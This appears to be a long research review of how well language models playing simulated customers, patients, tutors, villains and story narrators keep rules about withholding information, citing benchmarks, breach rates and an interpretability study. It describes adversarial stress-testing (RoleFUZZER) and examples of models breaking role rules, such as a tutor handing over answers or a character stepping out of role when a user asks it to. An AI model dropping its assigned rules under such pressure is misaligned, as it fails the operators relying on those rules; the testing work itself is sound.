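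Training systems often avoid the question by separating the role of patient from that of marker. Gao and colleagues used a different model for each. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* describes a psychiatry trainer in which a model reviews the finished transcript and must cite evidence from it for each verdict. The system also removes any facts about the patient that the trainee never uncovered, so the marker can't give credit for them.

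A sales trainer could run the missing experiment on a set of finished conversations. The same model would mark each conversation twice under the same rules, once as the customer and once as a neutral examiner, and the trainer would compare the false passes and false blocks. The set should include conversations in which the customer signed too early, since the marker may repeat her mistake.

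## Can a model in character withhold something until it is earned?

The sales customer withholds a signature. Other characters have to withhold something they could simply say or give. For example, a patient hides a symptom until the doctor asks about it, a tutor withholds the solution, or a villain refuses a truce. The persona prompt often contains the secret, so the model can see it from the start. Revealing it too early is a false pass, and withholding it too long is a false block.

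### Simulated people say too much

Models that play ordinary users tend to volunteer information. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail service tasks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its customers resembled the human ones. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

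The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and adapted to the service agent's mistakes without complaining. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Four models trained to imitate people scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

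The tasks didn't require these customers to keep a secret, so the study shows what they do by default, not whether they would break a rule against it. But coding agents followed rules less often when the rules opposed their defaults, and a rule that a customer must keep quiet about her budget opposes the default here.

Simulated patients have the same problem. Mohta and colleagues name oversharing as one of the two most common faults of patients played by language models, and *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a simulator for psychiatric assessment, also treats it as a known problem. Designers have tried various remedies:

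- *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) tells the patient to reveal only what the doctor directly asks for. A general question about symptoms should get the main complaint, without its duration, location or severity.
- *PatientAct* (2026) gives each fact about the patient a level from 1.0 to 4.0. A general emotional state comes out at 2.5, where the session starts, and the deepest memories only at 4.0.
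- *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* also describes how to hold back. At the guarded level, a patient named Alex talks at length, reveals little and turns emotional questions into practical details. (The same instructions limit her to one or two sentences per reply, which must make talking at length difficult.)

*Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to question patients, gives an example in which such a rule supposedly worked. The patient, a woman with stomach cancer, must not mention vomiting blood until the doctor specifically asks about it. In answer to two general questions, she mentions only her pain. When the doctor then asks about blood in her stool, she says she has lost weight and has vomited blood several times.

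The paper is generous in counting this as a success. Nobody had asked about vomiting or weight, and she never says whether there was blood in her stool. On a strict reading of "specific inquiry", this is a false pass. One conversation can't show how often that happens, but it does show that such rules depend on somebody deciding which questions are close enough. A model trained to play the doctor with this patient may learn that it doesn't need to ask the exact question.

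### A gate with five levels

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed rules for withholding, for the simulated user described earlier. The levels run from 0, where every conversation starts, to 4, which is deep trust. At levels 0 and 1, the persona may reveal only surface facts. At levels 2 and 3 it may also reveal feelings, and at level 4 it may also reveal deep vulnerabilities.

Each reply from the chatbot falls into one of eight classes, which determines the new level:

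| What the chatbot does | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Accurately reflects what the user feels | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Keeps supporting her for another exchange | Rises to 3 if it was 2 |
| Stays steady after an intimate disclosure | Rises to 4 if it was 3 |
| Maintains the existing warmth | No change |
| Rushes to give advice | No change |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
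| Touches one of the user's sore points | Falls by one |
| Judges or lectures | Falls by one |

The last two classes count as ruptures. After a rupture, the user also covers up what she was about to say, for example by playing it down, laughing it off or answering coldly. The chatbot never sees the level, so this behavior makes the retreat visible to it.

Take the woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet marriage prospects. Her sore points are hearing someone take her parents' side and hearing that she is no longer young. A short conversation might go like this:

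| The chatbot's reply | Level afterwards | Deepest material allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Says that being pushed again and again must be wearing | 2 | Feelings |
| Stays with that feeling and offers no advice | 3 | Feelings |
| Listens steadily as she talks about a man who left her | 4 | Deep vulnerabilities |
| Remarks that her parents mean well | 3 | Feelings |
| Says that it sounds hard and asks about her weekend | 1 | Surface facts |
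| Returns to the man who left her, steadily and without judging | 1 | Surface facts |
| Accurately names how alone she feels with all this | 2 | Feelings |

After the third reply she may admit that she is afraid of ending up alone. The remark about her parents lowers the level by one. The sixth reply would have earned deep trust at level 3, but it has no effect at level 1.

The bland question about her weekend lowers the level by two, and at level 4 it would have lowered it by three. A bland reply can therefore lower the level more than a lecture does. Liu and colleagues chose this so that a chatbot can't earn deep trust and then keep it with empty replies. At level 1, however, a lecture lowers the level by one and a bland reply leaves it unchanged, which they call a defect and intend to correct. Oddly, the table also has no reply that raises the level from 0 to 1, so a conversation can reach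 level 1 only by falling from a higher one.

A warm tone alone doesn't meet the condition for opening up. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that uses this simulated user, gives the example of a woman who is terrified of her coming wedding. In the warmest of three sample replies, a chatbot calls her sweetheart and assures her that the couple will be very happy. This brushes her fear aside, so she answers "mm." and closes up. She opens up to a cooler reply that recognises her fear of losing her say over her own life.

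Liu and colleagues also sketch a version for negotiation, but they haven't built or tested it. The other party first reveals their position, then the interests behind it, their constraints, and finally what they will do without a deal. Asking about interests instead of price moves them forward, and a threat sends them back to arguing over positions. A sales customer with a secret spending limit could follow the same sequence.

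### How often does the secret come out early?

To test whether a simulated user follows the gating condition, Liu and colleagues ran each persona through two conversations of 20 exchanges. The chatbot was supportive in one, and in the other it had instructions to lecture the user and bring up sore points. The main score is the share of personas who revealed feelings to the supportive chatbot minus the share who revealed them to the hostile one. Like the selectivity score for the car-wash questions, it is 0 if personas always reveal their feelings or never do.

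They also counted how often the hostile chatbot still obtained the deepest material, which should almost never happen. These are the results for 100 English personas:

| Who plays the user | Difference in revealing feelings | Deepest material revealed to the hostile chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the gate (three versions) | 0.59 to 0.68 | 3% to 5% |
| GPT-5.3 with a prompt | 0.60 | 8% |
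| DeepSeek V4 Pro with a prompt | 0.37 | 19% |
| A 235B model with a prompt but no gate training | 0.14 | 32% |

A strong model from 2026 can withhold things fairly well from a prompt alone, even over a fairly long conversation with several conditions in a row. GPT-5.3 was about as selective as the models trained to do this. The choice of model matters a great deal, though, since DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed its deepest secrets in almost one in five conversations with a chatbot that did everything wrong.

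The second column comes closest to a rate of false passes. Liu and colleagues also define "premature" disclosure, the share of turns in which the user reveals something behind a closed gate, but they don't publish that rate for each model. To detect it, an LLM judge labels every reply, and a program then replays the ladder to work out what the user was allowed to say at each point.

The program makes no mistakes, but the labels it relies on are less reliable. When GPT-5.5 labelled 3,000 of the same replies, it chose the same class as the judge for only 50.9% of them. Five people also sorted 145 items by depth, and their majority vote matched the original label for only 35% of the items in the deepest layer, compared with 33% for guessing. The gap between 8% and 32% is probably real despite these labelling problems, but the gap between 5% and 8% is too small to rely on.

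A stricter gate isn't necessarily more lifelike. In Chinese conversations, the trained user revealed deep material 20% of the time, compared with 31% to 37% for two groups of real people. Real people tended to disclose deep material after a gate had opened, but the gate didn't predict how deeply they would eventually disclose.

### What if the model can't read the gate?

Liu and colleagues then deleted from the prompt the definition of each gate and the labels that tied each secret to a gate. The prompt still contained the secrets, the user's sore points and a general rule that disclosures must be earned in order.

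GPT-5.3's score fell from 0.60 to 0.36. In a separate test with 321 personas, a model trained on the gate showed no detectable change. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.3 sustains the gate only by reading it at run time. That is slightly too strong, because GPT-5.3 kept three-fifths of its score. It still had other cues, since the prompt told it to withhold by default and almost always listed the secrets from shallow to deep.

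A weaker 35B model without gate training scored 0.24 with or without the gate information. Writing out a precise condition for each secret is therefore worthwhile with a strong model but won't help a weak one.

Training worked only with the right conversations. Three versions of the 35B model learned from different material:

- Real conversations between people and a chatbot gave a score of 0.08.
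- Artificial conversations gave 0.61.
- A mixture of both gave 0.52, which is not reliably different from 0.61.

The model could learn little from the real conversations, because the chatbot's performance was rated as good in only 2.28% of them. In the artificial ones, the same persona met both good and bad chatbots, so the model had examples of the persona revealing secrets to good chatbots and withholding them from bad ones.

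An overly open simulated user is easy to miss. When a prompted GPT-5.1 took over the role of the user, all 12 chatbots in one comparison scored higher, but none moved more than two places in the ranking. The chatbots also reached the deepest layer much more often. Similarly, a sales customer who gives in too easily would make every trainee look better than they are, but the best trainee would still come first.

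### Tutors, interviewers and a villain

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested models in roles that often require them to refuse what the user wants. It used fuzzing, a software testing method in which one program feeds another many different inputs to find the ones that break it. Here the inputs are simulated users. The system crosses four kinds of request with four ways of interacting and four rules per role, which gives 64 combinations, and it keeps generating users for the combinations it has covered least.

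The experiment used five roles and three models: Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, and the newer Gemma 4 31B. Each model played each role in 240 conversations of up to eight user messages, for a total of 3,600. GPT-5-mini played the users and also judged the replies. It agreed with human annotators on clear breaches 90.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

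The table shows the share of conversations with at least one clear breach, for rules that involve withholding something or staying in role:

| Role and rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: never give the final answer | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
| Interviewer: don't supply answers or reveal the scoring | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Financial adviser: understand the client before advising | 37.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
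| Web agent: get consent before sensitive actions | 17.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Villain: refuse friendship and alliances | 0.5% | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Villain: stay in character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |
| Villain: respect the player's safety signals | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |

The tutor's rule is never to give the answer, so nothing the student does can earn it. In one conversation, a student brings a calculus problem minutes before a quiz deadline. The tutor offers to work through it together, which sounds like teaching, but then does every step itself and leaves the student nothing to work out.

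The rules for the adviser and the web agent are true gates. The adviser may recommend something specific only after learning about the client's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. In one breach, the adviser told a client to move $500,000 into a savings account without asking about any of this. The web agent, which edits customer records, must ask a question that names the action and then wait for a yes. An instruction given before the question doesn't count as consent. A program also checked the saved records, and its results closely matched the judge's on consent (a kappa of 0.88).

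Models broke these two gates less often than Qwen3-32B broke the tutor's ban. This may be because a clarifying question only delays what the user wants, while the tutor must never provide it. But the roles and users also differ, so the table can't show whether that is the reason.

Tutors almost never revealed another student's private information (3.1% for Qwen3-32B, 0.5% for Gemma 4 and 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5). This is weaker evidence of discretion than it looks, because the model may often have had no such information to reveal.

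The model must play the villain Lord Malachar the Undying, an undead king who despises mortals, without ever stepping out of the story. It must also tone the scene down at once if the player says "lantern" or signals real discomfort. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 often ignored the signal and continued the scene. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always respected it, but dropped the character altogether in 73.0% of conversations. Ghate and colleagues suspect that each model falls back on a different habit learned in training.

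Claude Haiku 4.5 left the role mostly when players tried to pause the game or talk about it from outside. Some game designers would be happy with that, but it would be a bigger problem in a sales exercise. A trainee could say "let's step out of the role play for a second, what are you waiting to hear?", and the model might stop playing the customer and explain the rule.

### How to read the breach rates

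A figure like 83.6% comes from a deliberate search for failures, so it doesn't mean that five out of six ordinary students would get the answer from this tutor. The system generated users whose goals clashed with a particular rule, and by the last round 60% of its conversations were variations on scenarios that had gone badly before. Only 15% came from the starting examples without such targeting. The search also adapted to each model, which may exaggerate the differences between the models, and all three ran with as little reasoning as possible.

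On the other hand, these users were just impatient, worried or persistent, and human raters found 87.1% of their messages natural. A company that gives a tutor to thousands of students will have many who act the same way.

Most clear breaches came early, often without repeated pressure from the user. Qwen3-32B, playing the tutor, had clearly broken the rule being tested in 22% of conversations after one reply, 41% after three and 48% after seven. Conversations had at most eight user messages, so the test provides little evidence about the separate problem of models revealing secrets late in a long story.

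### Secrets a character can't know

A character can also reveal something it has no way of knowing, such as another character's secret. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 40 stories, stopped each partway through, and let six models play the main characters from there. Each character had a card with its traits, relationships and private knowledge. At five points the researchers interviewed the characters inside the story, and a judge compared the answers with the cards. At the first interview, a character failed if it mentioned a fact from someone else's card.

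The characters stayed close to their cards, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 that typically did not decline as the story went on. But the model plays each character from that character's card and the events so far, so it mostly doesn't have the other characters' unspoken secrets to leak. This is much easier than the sales customer's task, where the model has to withhold information that is in its own prompt.

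The experiment is more informative about why characters hold back. Zhang and colleagues checked what the model would do at 3,846 decisions without the persona, given only the character's name, location and factual memories. In about three-quarters of cases, the model's choice still fitted the persona. The persona demonstrably changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious without the persona, and in one case in six it waited where the persona called for pressing on. Only 7 of the 240 replayed stories ended with a goal achieved.

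The models that tell users too much therefore don't always give in. In a conflict between fictional characters, they tend to avoid decisive action. A villain who keeps his secret may be doing that rather than following the rule, so his scenes are worth rerunning without the rule, as with the sales customer.

Asking the character about its rule can't replace that check. A character's interview score didn't predict how much its persona changed its choices, so a model playing a customer may recite her signing rule perfectly and still sign too early.

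## Do gates hold through long prompts and long conversations?

When a simulated customer starts breaking her signing rule, the trainer may suspect that the persona prompt is too long, that it has too many rules or that the conversation has gone on too long. These causes are easy to confuse because they usually increase together. For instance, the earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that models follow longer prompts less well doesn't separate length from the number of rules. The two can vary separately, since a prompt could contain one rule and forty pages of company history, or forty rules on a single page.

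### One rule in a longer prompt

Coding agents read a configuration file at the start of each session, much like a system prompt. McMillan (2026), *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, put one test rule in such a file and varied what surrounded it. The rule required every function (a named block of code) that the agent wrote or changed to begin with a particular comment. Agents working without the rule never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so agents given the rule weren't following it by accident.

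The length of the file made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, followed the rule in 60.0% of functions when the file had 25 lines and in 64.0% when it had 500. The rule's position hardly mattered either. In a 250-line file, the agent followed the rule in 67.7% of functions when the rule was at the top and 61.8% when it was at the bottom, a gap that could be chance. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

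A few more paragraphs about the customer's firm may therefore have little effect on whether the model follows the signing rule. But adding a comment takes no judgement, and McMillan warns that rules with conditions can fail in other ways. A 500-line file is also short compared with what models can read.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested much longer prompts, but it measured recall rather than obedience. Five models received part of an invented encyclopedia, between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens long, and answered questions about single facts in it. All five were almost perfect up to about 64,000 tokens, far more than the 8,000 or so in a 6,000-word persona prompt. In longer prompts, layout could affect recall. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38.3% of the facts in plain text and at least 81.7% when the same text was formatted as a table, as prose or with headings and bullet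 points.

Long texts also made models reluctant to commit to an answer. When a question contained a false statement, such as the wrong diameter for a star, Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens but declined 70% of the time at 64,000. If something similar happened to the sales customer, she would be more likely to doubt that the trainee had asked about her budget than to imagine a question that was never asked, and this would cause false blocks.

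None of these experiments uses a persona prompt, and there seems to be no published test that lengthens a persona prompt while keeping its gate fixed. A trainer could easily run such a test by padding the customer's biography and replaying the same scenes.

### More rules in the same prompt

In a separate experiment, Eliav asked the models for short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. The table shows how often three of the models followed every rule:

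| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

More rules give a model more chances to fail, but that doesn't explain the whole decline. If Claude Sonnet 5's misses were independent, its score with ten rules would mean it followed each one 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would write a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules, but it did so only 23.8% of the time. The individual rules must have become harder to follow too, perhaps because dozens of compulsory words are difficult to fit into an essay of fixed length. That problem wouldn't affect a signing rule much.

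A rule's place in the list may affect how well a model follows it, but the evidence is mixed. *Instruction Capacity* shuffled the order of the rules and found that GPT-4o mini, from 2024, followed the first ones almost perfectly and the last ones worst. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models also follow early rules better, but that Claude and Gemini models follow later ones better. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent pattern in lists of up to ten rules. Position probably matters little in a short list, and the best position in a long list seems to depend on the model.

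The part of the prompt that contains the rule can matter more. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed identical instructions 26% of the time when they appeared in a software tool's description, and 65% when the prompt repeated them. Even so, an instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation as its location. Eliav also moved the whole list of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. This raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

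### More turns under the same rule

Early tests of long conversations used fairly short ones. *SysBench* (2024) paired each of 500 system prompts with five user messages and measured, among other things, how consistently a model followed the system prompt throughout the conversation. According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), models of the time found rules about role and format easier to follow than rules about actions, and a rule about signing a contract is closer to a rule about actions.

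Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, extended this to 50 turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The simulated user asks everyday questions and sets rules such as "Don't use any pronouns." An LLM judge checks every reply against all the rules in force. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. This is how far accuracy fell between the first reply and the last:

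| When the user sets the rules | All models, average | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 11% and 38% figures cited earlier come from this study. The first seems to describe the best model and the second the average, so comparing them exaggerates how much worse models do with several rules than with one.

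The third row partly reflects the growing number of rules. But models also did worse with three rules added one at a time than with three given at the start, when compared at the same point in the conversation. A trainer who gives the customer new rules halfway through an exercise is therefore likely to have more trouble than one who puts them all in the persona prompt.

In another version, the user replaced the old rule with a new one every five or ten turns. After each change, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So a long conversation doesn't in itself prevent a model from following a rule. The age of the rule, or the number of replies the model has written since receiving it, seems to matter more. This is a problem for a signing rule, which comes before the first message and may not matter until the fortieth.

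Some of the decline happened because the software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation became too long for a model to read, and those messages could include the one with the rule. Dropped messages can't explain the last row of the table, where no active rule was more than 15 turns old. The judge also failed 11.5% of replies that followed a rule, which makes all the scores too low but probably affects the trend less.

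*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models with EvolIF, in which a simulated user keeps adding, changing and dropping requirements and moves between topics. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row. GPT-5 did best of the ten models. Its conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, and it met every requirement in 14.1 of those turns. Llama 4 Maverick's conversations lasted 8.1 turns, and it met every requirement in 3.9.

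Many conversations ended around turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a sign of limits on how much complexity models can track. The stopping rule may partly explain the first cluster, because no conversation can end before the third turn, so those that go wrong from the start all end at around the same point.

Failures also tended to come in a row. GPT-5 met every requirement in 73% of its turns, but in only 29% of the turns that followed a failure. If its failures were independent, it would take about 68 turns on average to fail three times in a row. It may have repeated its mistakes or faced the same difficult requirement again. Either way, this supports the earlier suspicion that a customer who overlooks the budget question will keep overlooking it.

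### Why did another test find no decline?

Xu and colleagues found no effect of conversation length between four and ten turns. This is compatible with the other two results, because ten turns is far fewer than fifty, and because requirements accumulate over the conversation in EvolIF, so some of the decline there comes from the number of rules.

The two tests also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. In the shorter test, a strong model wrote them all, so none contained the tested model's own mistakes. In the 50-turn test, each model wrote its own replies, so if it broke the rule at turn 8, that reply stayed in the conversation as an example of breaking it. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters, for instance by giving a model 49 correct replies and asking for the fiftieth.

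The coding agents showed a similar decline as their own output accumulated. Each additional function in a session lowered the agent's odds of following the comment rule by an average of 5.6%, which more than halves the odds over 15 functions. On the dashboard task, compliance fell from 98% early in the session to 14% late in the session for one type of file, but stayed high for other types. McMillan noticed this difference between file types only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

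The persona may also fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models drift back towards their ordinary behaviour in long dialogues, and do so faster when the conversation has a task to complete, as a sales conversation does. This could make a gate more or less reliable. Models with a persona followed instructions less well than models without one, so a fading character might obey the signing rule better, but she might also lose the bad temper that was helping her to refuse.

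### A hundred films and an impatient player

The rules in these tests apply all the time. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, used rules that are closer to gates. They turned the plots of 100 films into interactive stories, in which a model narrates and a player takes the part of one character. Their benchmark, NCP-Bench, gives each story an average of 17 starting facts, 15 plot steps and 12 "commitments" of three kinds:

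- Something must stay true for part of the story. For example, the player remains undercover until exposed.
- One event must come before another, such as an alliance before a betrayal.
- The player must achieve something, such as obtaining the evidence.

The second kind is a gate, because the betrayal may happen only if the alliance has already formed.

Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as a difficult player who sees only the visible story and tries to skip ahead. In *Iron Man*, for example, the player might try to escape in armour that Tony Stark hasn't built yet. The narrator may block such a move but must acknowledge it and explain what happens.

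After every reply, an auditor, also Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the narrator has contradicted an established fact, broken a commitment or ignored the player's action. If a second check confirms the conflict, the story ends. Otherwise, the auditor updates the list of facts and the story continues for up to 100 turns.

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, lasted longest of the six models, but only 42% of its stories were still free of conflict after 20 turns. These are the results for all six:

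| Narrator | Average turns | Fact conflict | Ignored player | Commitment conflict | Commitment conflicts per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 31% | 24% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8 | 64% | 11% | 32% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 68% | 26% | 33% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 23% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 12% | 47% | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 11% | 54% | 18.8 |

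The percentages are shares of stories, and they can add up to more than 100% because one reply can cause several kinds of conflict. The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts for narrators that last longer and so have more chances to break a commitment. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 broke commitments about 26 times as often as GPT-5.2, although their shares of stories were 54% and 24% respectively.

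In *Halloween*, Laurie must not become aware of Michael before he escapes from the sanatorium, but the narrator broke this commitment by having her call out, "Michael... Is that you?" In *Toy Story*, the narrator gave away Buzz Lightyear's name while denying he was there, telling Woody, who hadn't yet heard of him, that nothing "reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear". A sales customer can make the same mistake by complaining that nobody has offered her a written guarantee.

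### Did the narrators get worse over time?

The share of stories without a conflict can only fall over time, even if a narrator is as reliable at turn 50 as at turn 1. A constant risk of 4.2% per turn would leave 42% of stories without a conflict after 20 turns, but it would also give an average length of about 23 turns. GPT-5.2's stories averaged 33, so its risk per turn must have been lower later on. The stories that survive may simply be the easier ones, so this doesn't show that the model improved. But there is no sign here that it followed the rules less reliably as stories went on.

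Kimi K2.5 usually failed within three turns, so long conversations can't explain most of its failures. The tutors that Ghate and colleagues tested also broke their rules mostly early in the conversation.

Forgetting is not a good explanation either. Ma and colleagues partly blame the models' need to reconstruct the state of the story from the conversation, but the narrator's prompt contains the commitments and current facts at every turn. The prompt also makes advancing the plot the highest priority, which conflicts with rules about what has to wait.

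A narrator can also last a long time by letting very little happen. GPT-5.2 got through 9.9% of the plot on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 got through 15.4% in half as many turns. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but completed only one of 13 plot steps. Similarly, a role-played customer who hardly ever signs can avoid signing too early. When one of the researchers narrated *Iron Man*, they completed all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict. This is only one story, and the researcher knew the test well, but it shows that a narrator can follow the rules and still advance the plot.

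### Friendlier players and better memory

Ma and colleagues ran two further tests on GPT-4o mini, now an old model, with GPT-5.4 mini as the auditor. In one, the player cooperated with the story. In the other, the player was still difficult, but the narrator used HiAgent, a memory system that summarises what has happened.

| Version | Average turns | Fact conflict | Ignored player | Commitment conflict |
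|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult player | 22.2 | 60% | 13% | 26% |
| Cooperative player | 46.1 | 56% | 18% | 9% |
| Difficult player, added memory | 30.1 | 59% | 38% | 4% |

With a cooperative player, the share of stories with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 9% even though the stories lasted twice as long, so the risk per turn fell about sixfold. Much of the trouble with gates therefore came from players pushing against them. The narrator ignored the cooperative player in more stories, but less often per turn.

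Most of the cooperative stories still ended in a conflict, usually over a fact. None of them achieved all the player's goals, whereas two stories with a difficult player did. The sales customer may wrongly pass a polite trainee less often than a pushy one, but she could still contradict what she said about her budget ten minutes earlier.

The memory system reduced broken commitments even more, from 26% to 4%, but the share of stories in which the narrator ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries lost the details of what the player had done. Losing such details would be a serious problem for a two-part gate. A summary might record that the trainee "discussed pricing" but leave out that they asked about the budget, and the customer would then refuse a trainee who had met both conditions.

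### How reliable was the auditor?

All these results depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as a conflict. To check how much the choice of auditor matters, Ma and colleagues had three models audit stories narrated by GPT-4o mini. The share of stories with a fact conflict was similar, at 60% to 67%, but the share with a broken commitment was 26% with GPT-5.4 mini, 32% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% with GPT-5.2. Four of the six narrators in the main comparison were within nine points of each other on broken commitments, so their order could easily change with another auditor. The choice of auditor is less likely to explain the much higher rates for Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5.

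Human experts also reviewed the final results of 100 GPT-4o mini stories. They disputed only four, all fact conflicts in borderline cases, such as whether a character had really learned something. This suggests that the auditor rarely raises false alarms. The review is weaker evidence about conflicts the auditor missed, because those don't end a story and may be in any earlier reply. A sales trainer who uses an automatic auditor should also read some of the conversations it passed, especially those where the customer signed.

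## Why do models fail to apply a condition they were given?

The narrators of the film stories broke commitments that were included in every prompt, so a model can fail to apply a condition it has just read. There are four plausible causes. The model may misjudge whether the condition holds, or judge it correctly but write a reply that doesn't match. It may continue the pattern of the conversation so far. Or it may prioritise something else over the rule, such as the user's wishes or its own view of what is best.

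These causes overlap. A model can misjudge whether the condition is met (a trigger error) or judge it correctly and then ignore that judgement (an execution error). A tendency to go along with the conversation or the user's wishes could cause either error.

### A simple rule, seen from inside

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers for every token, changes it a little and passes it on, and the final list at the last token determines the next word. Researchers can read and change these numbers in open-weight models, so they can look for the step where a model computes whether a condition holds.

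In August 2026, Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three small models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B. The main rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model had to output the animal for that number.

The researchers use a method called activation patching. They run the model on a donor prompt and save the numbers that one layer produces at the last token. Then they run the model on a base prompt, replace the same layer's numbers with the saved ones, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that layer carries information the answer depends on.

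An ordinary donor can't show what that something is. Suppose the base prompt has the number 7, so the answer is "dog", and the donor has the number 3. If the answer changes to "cat", the copied numbers may have meant "the condition is false" or simply "say cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore added donors with a swapped rule, under which numbers greater than 5 give "cat" and the others give "dog". The condition and the answer word now point in different directions:

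| Donor prompt | Donor's own answer | Base answer if the layer carries the condition | Base answer if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, number 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, the effect of copies made at layers 20 to 22 depended on whether the condition was true. Copies from the swapped rule never changed the answer when its condition was true, and changed it at least 97% of the time when it was false. One layer later, the effect depended on the answer word instead. So the model first computes whether the condition holds and then turns the result into a word.

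The researchers repeated this in six languages with three models, for a total of 18 combinations. In 17 of them, a single layer met a strict standard for carrying the condition separately from the answer. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which reached 57% where the standard was 60%, but met the standard at a different layer.

They also looked for a reusable second step, a part of the model that turns "true" into whichever answer the rule prescribes, but didn't find one. An edit that reliably turned "dog" into "cat" almost never turned "fox" into "owl", although in Gemma-3-4B the edit still worked when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese.

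The models answered 93% to 100% of the prompts correctly, depending on the combination, when guessing would give about 50%. Even small models can therefore follow a simple conditional. The eight worked examples must have helped, though, and persona prompts rarely include any. The conditions were also very clear, since each concerned one digit or letter. Thavarasa and Sukumar didn't test compound conditions such as "a and b", so there is still no evidence of how models process a two-part gate internally.

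Thavarasa and Sukumar's analysis also leaves out every item for which the model got one of the prompts wrong. It shows that judging and acting are separate steps when the model answers correctly, so an execution error is possible, but it can't show which step fails when the model answers incorrectly. The method could be extended to do that. If a model's middle layers represent that the guarantee is missing and the customer signs anyway, the model judged correctly but acted wrongly. Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest this kind of monitoring, though it requires access to the model's internals.

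The best evidence so far that models misjudge conditions comes from their behavior in a test where Qi and colleagues deleted the conditions from rules the models had broken.

### Does the model know but not act?

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, argue that the second step is the weak one. They used everyday dilemmas like the car-wash question, where an obvious option ignores a practical constraint. Each of 100 scenarios came in four versions:

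- The constraint applies, but nobody mentions it.
- A small change removes the constraint.
- An extra sentence states the constraint.
- An extra sentence of similar length says something neutral.

The neutral sentence is a good control because adding any sentence might make a model read more carefully. Stating the constraint raised Llama 4's accuracy by 29 points more than the neutral sentence did, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's by only 2 points more.

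The researchers compared each model's accuracy with and without the constraint. Seven of the 14 models did clearly better when the constraint applied, by 13 to 29 points, because they kept giving the cautious answer when it was removed. Two did clearly worse, GPT-OSS-20B by 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 19, because they tended to miss constraints that applied. The other five were about equally accurate in both cases.

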